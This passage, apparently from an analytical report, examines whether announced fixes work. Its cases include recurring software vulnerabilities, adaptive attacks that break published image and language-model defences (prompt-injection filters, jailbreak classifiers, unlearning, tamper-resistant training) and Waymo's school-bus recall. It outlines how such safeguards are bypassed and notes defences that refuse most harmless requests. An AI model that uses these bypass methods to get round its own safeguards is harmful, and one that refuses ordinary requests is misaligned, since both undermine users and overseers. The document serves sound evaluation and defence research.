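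AI may be part of the reason they could. *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the rise in Terra's data came in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced models specialised in security. Those models can't have contributed much at first, because the companies released them later and only to approved partners. But other AI tools were available, and Antipov mentions specialists who used AI to work out in an hour what a patch for MikroTik had changed. Terra did not attribute the rise to AI, and Afonso and colleagues say their data cannot establish AI as a cause.

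Fixes may also have got worse. Maintainers have more to fix. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that the company published 2,903 CVE records in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Maintainers are also working on bigger programs. Among the vulnerable npm packages, the median size was roughly 250 lines in 2021–2022 but had reached 6,100 lines by 2026, with no package counted twice. AI-written patches might be another cause, but Afonso and colleagues found a declared AI contribution in only 12 of the 245 patches they could measure for 2026. Undeclared use could be much higher.

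The 61 recurrences in AI agents and tools are hard to interpret for this reason. They followed the previous advisory by a median of 11 days, which could mean that developers rushed both the code and the fixes, or that many people were looking for bugs in a fashionable product. A fair test would take random samples of fixes from 2023 and 2026 and give the same people, with the same tools, the same time to break each one. The evidence best supports scrutiny as the main cause of the rise, but without such a test nobody can say how much of the rise it explains.

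Terra's other main finding concerns the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Fixes for those vulnerabilities later drew a notice of failure at about four times the rate of the same vendors' other fixes. Because the comparison is within vendors, the difference can't be explained by careless companies having more bugs on the list. Yomtov thinks the likely reason is that more people study a patch for a bug that criminals are using. The difference could also arise because vendors rush out patches for such bugs, or because a bad patch lets attacks continue and so helps put the bug on the list.

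### Tracing new flaws back

Working backward from 24 flaws exploited in 2020, Project Zero judged 6 of them (25%) to be "closely related" to earlier flaws. Judging one case differently would change the share by about four percentage points. "Closely related" is also a looser test than "left open by a bad patch", so in some of the six cases the earlier fix may have done all that its maker claimed.

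Terra's newer count for the Linux kernel is much lower. Antipov reports that, as of 8 October 2026, 3.2% of the kernel's recorded vulnerabilities had arisen in code that developers added to fix another vulnerability. The share was about 10% in two heavily revised parts of the kernel, which handle file sharing and network traffic scheduling. These figures cover only flaws that a fix created, whereas Project Zero also counted flaws that were related to older ones and that a fix had left in place. Project Zero's flaws were also ones that attackers had chosen to use, and knowing about one flaw makes it easier for attackers to find and use related ones.

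The finding that 45% of npm advisories were recurrences is another backward count, and it is easy to misread. Afonso and colleagues counted a recurrence only if the earlier patch had blocked the earlier attack, and the new flaw may also be in a different part of the package. A recurrence therefore disproves a claim that the patch had rid the package of that type of flaw, but not a claim that it had fixed one particular flaw.

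Backward tracing also depends on someone noticing that two flaws are connected. In February 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows Shell that the hacking group APT28 was already using. The security company Akamai found that, after the patch, an attacker could still make Windows contact an outside server and give away a form of the user's password. Microsoft fixed that in April under a new CVE number, and CISA later added the new flaw to its list as well. According to Markovic, the April advisory doesn't mention the February one, so a researcher who relied on Microsoft's advisories would have recorded two unrelated flaws.

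### Roundcube: four attempts at one flaw

Roundcube is open-source software for reading email in a browser. In March 2026 its developers patched a server-side request forgery flaw. The flaw let an attacker make the mail server send a request to an address of their choice. This is dangerous because a server can often reach machines inside its owner's network that outsiders can't.

The developers' patch blocked links to private addresses, which belong to such internal machines. Before following a link, the program checked the link's address against a list of forbidden ones. Replaying the original attack would probably have shown that the patch worked.

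A computer accepts several spellings of the same numerical address, just as a date can be written "10 May" or "10/5". The check blocked the usual spelling of a forbidden address but let some of the others through. It also missed domain names. Anyone who owns a domain name can point it at any address, including a private one. Such a name passed the check, and the server then looked it up and connected to the forbidden machine.

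Closing these gaps took three more CVE records, in May, July and August. The March check in effect examined how an address was written, but the danger depended on where the connection went. A more thorough fix works when the connection is made, after any spelling or name has been resolved to one actual address. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training site, praises a fix of this kind in Indico, a program for organising events. Indico now keeps the result of each name look-up for the length of a request, so an attacker can't get one address past the check and then switch to another.

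PentesterLab also explains why capable developers keep making this mistake. Frameworks now protect against most common web flaws by default, but developers have to build their own defence against server-side request forgery, and each rule they add tends to cover one case and miss another. Terra's data are consistent with this explanation. Antipov reports that server-side request forgery is 4.6 times as common among failed fixes as among vulnerabilities in general. The ratio is 11 for prototype pollution, a JavaScript flaw that developers also tend to fix by blocking particular inputs.

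In 2018, the developers of Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, tried to block dangerous links with a list of forbidden terms. According to Woo and colleagues, the developers had to patch Electron again because the list did not handle uppercase and lowercase letters correctly.

The Roundcube chain also shows how much a failure rate depends on what a study counts. A study that follows only original fixes would count one fix and one failure. If each release before August left a gap that a later one closed, a study that follows every patch would count four fixes and three failures. A study that traces vulnerabilities back to their origins would find that three of the four stemmed from an earlier fix.

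### Why fixes miss, and how long the gaps last

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 failed security fixes in the Linux kernel to find out what went wrong. They found the cases by searching 17 databases and mailing lists for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", finishing in August 2022. Because the sample contains only failures, it can help explain why fixes fail but not how often. In 11 cases the patch left part of the original flaw unrepaired, and in the other 15 it repaired the flaw wrongly or introduced a new one.

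Some developers stopped a crash at the point where it occurred without finding out what had led to it. In a 2015 case, the kernel crashed because it followed an invalid pointer. The first patch dealt with the pointer, but the underlying cause was that two parts of the kernel could interfere with each other, so the second patch added a lock to prevent this. AECL made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it improved the switches without having shown that a switch had caused the overdose.

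Other developers understood the flaw but overlooked a copy of it. The kernel supports many file systems and many kinds of processor, often with nearly identical code for each. A 2016 patch fixed one flaw in several file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory, so the flaw was given another CVE record the next year.

In the remaining cases, the developers knew what to do but did it incorrectly. One patch was supposed to clear two pieces of memory so they could not leak old data. The programmer typed the first piece's name twice, and the second went uncleared for 1,564 days. Another patch put a check in the right function but after a point where the program could exit the function early, so the program sometimes skipped the check.

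Liu and colleagues then searched for unreported failures from the second cause, overlooked copies. They looked through the patches for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities for ones that made the same change in many similar places, and checked whether any place was missing. They found two incomplete patches. Developers had already completed one of them without announcing it. The other, a memory-protection patch from 2017, covered the dozen processor types that needed it at the time. It became incomplete in 2018, when other developers added support for a new processor, NDS32, by reusing existing code and did not carry the patch over.

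Inexperience explains only some of these errors. Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes, so developers who had worked on those files made most of them. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch created a new vulnerability, its author was almost always a veteran of the project, often a founder or core developer. They recommend rigorous review even for senior contributors. Veterans probably write many of the security patches, so this finding doesn't show that they are more likely than newcomers to make mistakes.

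Most of the gaps in the Linux cases came to light between 50 and 200 days after the first patch. Woo and colleagues found a median delay of 64 days, but the average was 168 because a few supplements came years later. Li and Paxson found that the follow-up typically came 181.5 days after an incomplete fix but only 33 days after a fix that had introduced a new error. The difference makes sense because a new error can disrupt ordinary users, who complain, while an incomplete fix looks fine to anyone who isn't looking for the hole. A study that stopped after three months would therefore catch most of the new errors but fewer than half of the incomplete fixes.

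## Experiments: published AI defences tested again

The npm re-test replayed old attacks against new patches, so it could not detect new ways around them. Machine-learning researchers have run a harder re-test, in which they study how a defence published as effective works and then build an attack designed to beat it, called an adaptive attack. Five studies have each tested between eight and thirteen defences this way. The defences did best in 2018, when two of nine held up.

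### The worst allowed input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known case, a change too small to notice makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Commercial products still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used altered images to mislead six commercial models in 22% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the task.

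A claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may change. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images, researchers commonly let the attacker move each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The robust accuracy of a model is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change within the limit:

robust accuracy = average over images *i* of min over allowed δ of [*f*(*xᵢ* + δ) = *yᵢ*]

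Here *f* is the model, *xᵢ* an image, *yᵢ* its correct label and δ a change to the image. The square bracket equals 1 if the model's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as a failure if even one change makes the model mislabel it.

Nobody can check every change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 settings within the limit, so the number of allowed changes has almost 3,800 digits. An attack tries a tiny selection of them. If it finds nothing harmful, the image counts as correct, even if a harmful change exists. Therefore:

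robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack

Suppose a harmful change exists for 40 of 100 images, but an attack finds it for only 10. The measured accuracy is 90%, but the robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better attack can bring the measured figure down towards the true one. No attack within the limit can show that the true figure is higher than an earlier attack found, apart from chance variation in small samples.

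### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which describes how the model's error would change if each colour value in the image went up or down a little. The attacker calculates the gradient, shifts the image in the direction that increases the error, and repeats both steps.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless for finding harmful inputs but leaves those inputs in place. The attack's search stalls, so the model scores well on the test. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives an extreme example on a sample of CIFAR-10 images, in which a model with a true robust accuracy below 20% scored 90.8% under a weak test.

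*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a design can keep an attacker from measuring a useful slope. It may include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the slope differs each time the attacker measures it. Or it may run so many calculations in sequence that the slope shrinks to nothing or grows too large to use. Designers sometimes do this deliberately, but often don't realise they have done it.

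In a sound test of a defence, attackers do better when they may change the image more, and always succeed when they may change it without limit. Attackers who can see inside the model do at least as well as those who can't. If the published results break one of these rules, the attack was not working properly, and a high score is little evidence that the defence works.

A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines predictions from several noisy copies of an image, at different resolutions and from different layers of the model. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, a respected package of standard attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that AutoAttack succeeded 52% of the time on CIFAR-100, an image collection with a hundred kinds of object, while their own adaptive attack succeeded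 more than 85% of the time.

The success rates understate the relative gap between the two attacks, because both include the roughly 36% of images that the model mislabelled without any attack. AutoAttack added about 16 percentage points of error, while the adaptive attack added about 50.

Zhang and colleagues improved their attack in stages using only known techniques, and the model's measured accuracy fell from 48% to 35%, 22%, 20% and finally 14%. A quick check would have shown earlier that the original attack was unreliable. When they modified the model so that every image was certain to have a harmful change nearby, that attack found one only 60% of the time.

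A faulty attack can also make a defence look worse than it is. The first version of this re-test had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The team now recommends saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

### Image defences from 2017 to 2020

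In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting altered images. They took every method from the first seven papers on the subject, so they could not favour the weak ones. They tried each detector against an attacker who didn't know it existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the design but had no access to the trained detector.

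Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. The informed attacker evaded it every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without the detector.

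Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the accepted defences that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except for two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of those completely and one partly.

Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. Almost no papers proposing defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet their claims were still unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from three top conferences, choosing only one when several used the same idea. All thirteen were less robust than their designers had claimed.

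Many designers had tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams before publishing. Twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and one did not respond.

All thirteen defences had been overstated, but a few still gave some protection. Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of them to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. Its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training, an older and simpler method, achieves. Another defence weakened adversarial training when the two were combined. Its designers measured 50% accuracy under attack for the combination, but the re-test found 32%, while adversarial training alone gives more than 40%.

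### Language-model defences

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model will read, to make the model act against its user. Neither has a natural equivalent of the limit of 8 on each colour value, because almost any text might be an attack.

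Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness is harder to define and measure for language models than for image classifiers. A mislabelled panda is plainly an error, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. If a defence uses the same model to block answers, it can get a perfect score because it misses the same harmful answers as the judge.

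Many designers went back to testing against fixed attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester prepares attacks against a model without the defence, then runs the same attacks with the defence on.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) re-tested eight defences on two small AI agents, models that can use tools such as email. On one agent, the fixed attacks succeeded in 56% of cases with no defence and in as few as 12% with a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half the cases against every defence. On the other agent, the fixed attacks succeeded in only 9% of cases even with no defence, so most of its apparent safety came from weak attacks. The tests used 100 cases and gave the attacker access to the models'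 internals, which attackers of commercial products usually don't have.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported a broader re-test by a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team chose twelve defences to cover the main techniques. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some plant a secret signal that an attack should disturb. For most of the twelve, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

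Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompt-based defences that had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters still let through 71% of attacks. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares what it does, relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Attacks built with that knowledge succeeded 95% of the time, but those built without it still succeeded 76% of the time.

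Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of cases, the participants together found a successful attack for every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The team checked its attacks by hand, so the results do not depend on an unreliable automated judge. However, it tested the twelve defences using their original designers' tests, which varied, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

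| Re-test | Defences | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors of altered images | All methods in the first seven papers | All 10 beaten, though 2 helped on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 image defences | Papers at one conference claiming to withstand full access, without a proof | 6 beaten completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 image defences | Varied ideas from three conferences | All 13 weaker than claimed |
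| Zhan and colleagues | 8 defences against prompt injection | A representative selection | Attack success above 50% against all 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection | A selection covering the main techniques | All 12 bypassed, most more than 90% of the time |

The first two rows come closest to true base rates because the re-testers tested nearly every defence that met a simple rule. In the other three, the re-testers could have favoured easy targets. That is unlikely to explain much of the result for the thirteen image defences, since Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they had initially selected. The re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere does not belong in the table because it covers only one defence, and researchers have little reason to publish a failed attempt to break a single defence.

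Adding up the rows would be a mistake because the studies define failure differently and the two language-model studies overlap. Both include the same commercial detector and a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nicholas Carlini is an author of four of the five studies. This casts little doubt on the successful attacks, since other researchers can run them, but it means the results show what some of the most skilled attackers can do.

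### Claims that a model has lost dangerous knowledge

Some developers try to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. This method, called unlearning, uses further training to try to erase a subject, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Success would matter most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers inside the model) anyone can download. Users can then switch off any filters around the model and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, until it stops refusing.

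After unlearning, a model may still hold knowledge that it can't produce when questioned, but testers often conclude from its failure to answer that the knowledge is gone. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) re-tested a method called RMU, whose designers had failed to draw out the erased knowledge through questions, and recovered all of it using access to the model's weights. Another method, NPO, held up better.

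*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports similar results for several common unlearning methods. Whenever unlearning had left a model's other abilities largely intact, the researchers recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on knowledge from its initial training. For example, a model that had answered 70% of the questions correctly before unlearning would have got back to at least 62% or so. A claim that the model had lost this knowledge would therefore have been false, even if it had stopped answering the questions.

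Tamper-resistant training has the more modest aim of making safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described one such method, TAR, as the first to prove robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", which limits the claim to the paper's own tests. Researchers later found that small variations in the fine-tuning could defeat TAR. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) then tried attacks that need no fine-tuning. The 2024 paper had not promised protection against those, so the fine-tuning attacks are better evidence against its claim, though the distinction hardly matters to anyone worried about misuse.

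Designers of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps, where a step is one small update to the weights. In tests by outsiders, the best defences last only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Five of the models had special defences, and for those the team used the weights that the designers had released, so errors in recreating the defences could not explain the results. They searched for the most damaging settings but rejected any that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10%. An automated grader rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. For every model, including the five with special defences,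 at least one attack raised this rating above 0.74.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents, including many harmless ones. Their two-stage filter, which gave suspicious documents a second check, used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

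The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text, more than ten times what the team's comparison methods withstood. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on harmless text did not bring the biology knowledge back, though it quickly undid the comparison methods.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning can reveal hidden knowledge quickly, whereas an attacker has to teach the model missing knowledge, which is still possible with enough suitable text and computing power. Each attack in the study took about 17 hours on two processors, so a well-equipped amateur could run 10,000 steps. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the method's own designers, and outsiders testing other methods have found much lower figures than the designers reported.

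Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could find it. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The study used multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for the ability to cause harm, so it did not test whether filtering would stop someone from making a weapon.

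*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that data filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does less for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. It cites another team's finding that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It is also unclear how to filter out knowledge of hacking without losing knowledge of how to stop hackers. Data filtering is the most promising fix of this kind so far, but developers have to decide to use it before they train the model.

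### Image defences that survived, and their cost

Adversarial training has survived repeated attempts to break it. During training, the developer repeatedly alters images to fool the current version of the model and teaches it to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues tested the best-known version under attack, measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and did not overturn its designers' claims. An ordinary model labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly but has almost no protection against such attacks.

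Adversarially trained models usually do worse on ordinary images, and training takes longer because each step includes an attack. This partial protection is also weaker against kinds of change that weren't used in training. Nasr and colleagues think that language-model developers have copied the method badly by training on fixed lists of old attacks. The image version works because it creates new attacks against the model as it learns.

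Certified defences replace the search for attacks with a proof. The developer calculates a share of images for which no allowed change can alter the correct label. This certified accuracy is a lower bound, so it completes the earlier inequality:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack

If the lower and upper bounds on a model's true accuracy under attack are 40% and 45%, no future attack within the limit can push it below 40%. In randomised smoothing, a widely used form of certification, the model labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The guarantee is statistical, with a small chance of error. Labelling one image may take 1,000 runs of the model, which would be expensive in a busy product.

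A certificate covers only changes within the stated limit, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs for language models, because nobody has found a precise way to define either the allowed attacks or the harmful answers.

Some narrower problems have precise definitions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A developer knows which passwords must not leave the system, so code can look for them, but it is much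 harder to write a rule that recognises all dangerous advice.

A defence can also stop attacks by making the model useless, so an attack success rate of zero means little unless the designer also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests. A 2026 survey of jailbreaks, also titled *SoK* but unrelated to the software-security paper, includes a test of several defences on a small Llama model. Two of them stopped every attack but also refused every harmless request. Another stopped every attack but refused 47% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the model with no added defence.

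### Anthropic's public challenge

In 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. The claim being tested covered only how well these classifiers guarded one model against certain kinds of dangerous request, and the challenge ran for a set period. One qualifying jailbreak would disprove a claim that nobody could get past the classifiers, but not a claim that they made jailbreaks rare.

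A public challenge has an advantage over a company's own test because the people searching for weaknesses want to find them and bring a wider range of ideas. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, some of which outsiders had submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking safeguards in real use, and the rest from academic papers.

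The result of a challenge to break a defence is hard to interpret without knowing how hard people tried. If ten people fail in an afternoon, a determined attacker may still succeed in a week. There is much better evidence that a defence works when hundreds of skilled people fail to break it over several months with a large prize on offer. The organiser should publish the number of serious participants, the time they spent, the rewards and the rules for what counted as success. Even then, the result applies only to the version that people attacked, and companies often update their models without announcing it.

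### Do these failure rates apply to whole products?

Most of the re-tests examined one defence at a time, but a commercial chatbot may combine a trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs. Its developer may also watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. If three defences each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, one attack in a thousand would get through all three.

Layers of defence don't fail independently when an attacker searches for an input that passes all of them. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. But they gave the attackers a lot of computing power and, in some cases, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether someone could break a defence, not how much effort that would take. A product that hides those scores and bans users after repeated attempts could be considerably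 harder to attack.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested three leading models of early 2026 in 21 scenarios. An attacker's first attempt succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs, depending on the model. When an AI attacker could study the replies and try up to 15 times, it succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0% of runs. These rates are far below 90%, though the attackers had far fewer attempts than in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

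Repeated attempts could explain much of the increase. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 15 attempts would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning anything from the replies. A company can therefore report an accurate success rate for single attempts that still understates the risk from a patient attacker.

A model with a low overall attack success rate can also be weak in a particular scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, 8.3%, but in one scenario attackers succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the other two models. Because each scenario had so few runs, Claude's true rate in that scenario could be anywhere from 36% to 80%. That rate matters more than the average to an attacker who can choose the scenario.

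Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that several imperfect layers of defence may together be safe enough. This is plausible for hazards such as spam, where each attack does limited damage and stopping most attacks prevents most of the harm, but less reassuring where one successful attack could be disastrous. Users can also remove the layers around an open-weight model, so those layers offer no lasting protection.

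The re-tests give good reason to distrust a claim that rests only on fixed attacks or on the designer's own adaptive tests, though they don't show how likely a particular attack is to succeed against a particular product. When a company announces that a new layer of defence has cut jailbreaks to nearly zero, the most useful question is whether skilled outsiders attacked the whole product, knew how the new layer worked, and had time to keep trying.

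## Observation: fixes announced for AI products in public use

Once an AI product is on sale, people test its fixes by using it. School-bus cameras film driverless cars, reporters type requests into chatbots, and regulators collect crash reports. This evidence covers whole products in ordinary conditions, which the re-tests of research defences mostly left out. But little of it comes from planned tests, so it is often unclear whether the fix was running or how many chances it had to fail.

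The companies' wording causes another difficulty. Many announcements promise an improvement without naming a level, and later trouble can't refute a promise like that.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs driverless taxis. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to wait until the bus moves on. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district put cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who don't stop.

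NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA wrote that the car passed both the bus's crossing arm and its stop arm.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with the agency, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software could wrongly treat a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and send it past the bus.

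Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and wrote to the school district the same day. The district's reply, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes the letter as a reassurance that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. By 20 November, the date of the reply, the district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after the reassurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during school travel hours until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying it believed the updates were enough to improve safety.

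Those five violations don't show that the new software failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old version. If the district described Waymo's letter accurately, the five violations do disprove the assurance that the updates were in place.

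On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It claimed only an improvement, saying it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

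The filing of 10 December, which covered 3,067 vehicles, was more specific. It stated that the updated system "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying still for a school bus. Because the claim is that one specific error no longer occurs, it can be proved wrong. As evidence, the filing mentions "successful validation" of the update but gives no test results.

### What the cameras recorded afterwards

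The district caught another Waymo car illegally passing a school bus on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists four more violations, on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January. These five bring the total to 24, the figure the district confirmed to the press in mid-January.

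In its November letter, the district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. Five violations in the eight weeks after 17 November is about 0.6 a week, but the schools were closed for part of that time. If they were closed for three weeks, the rate was one per school week. Waymo claimed a "material improvement" since the update, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. The figures are compatible with that, but with so few violations, a fall from 1.5 to one a week could easily be chance.

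NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the 12 January violation in detail. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its system then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop.

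On a strict reading, this violation doesn't count against the recall filing, which was about a different error. The car stayed where it was until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. But remote assistants are part of Waymo's service, and a child stepping off the bus is in the same danger either way. A claim that Waymo's cars now waited for school buses would have been false.

The recall may also have dealt with only part of the original problem. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the error it had found, the earliest from 25 September. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, and the first, on 19 August, came before the faulty software was released. At least seven of the 19 seem to have had another cause. The update included other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses, but Waymo didn't describe them in the filing or claim there that they eliminated any problem. AECL's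 first Therac-25 repair also dealt with one suspected cause of a hazard that had several.

By the time the district had caught Waymo's cars 19 times, it had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to motorists of all kinds, so Waymo accounted for less than 0.3% of them. That share doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers, because nobody has published how many stopped buses each group encountered. The district's police objected to the repeat violations. An official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning".

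### The regulator's second look

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That share doesn't show whether incidents became less frequent, because the two periods were very different in length. The faulty software had been in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. If there were 20 incidents in nine school weeks before the fix and 30 in 35 school weeks after it (invented figures), 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.9. The real rates can't be worked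 out, because NHTSA's filing marks the total count as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer holidays and Waymo's later software changes. The November 2025 fix could have been inadequate even if the cars now behave well, so the narrow claim in the recall filing is still undecided.

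Waymo has had less success with closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Waymo called this "an area of improvement". By the autumn its cars were on freeways again, and they had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide.

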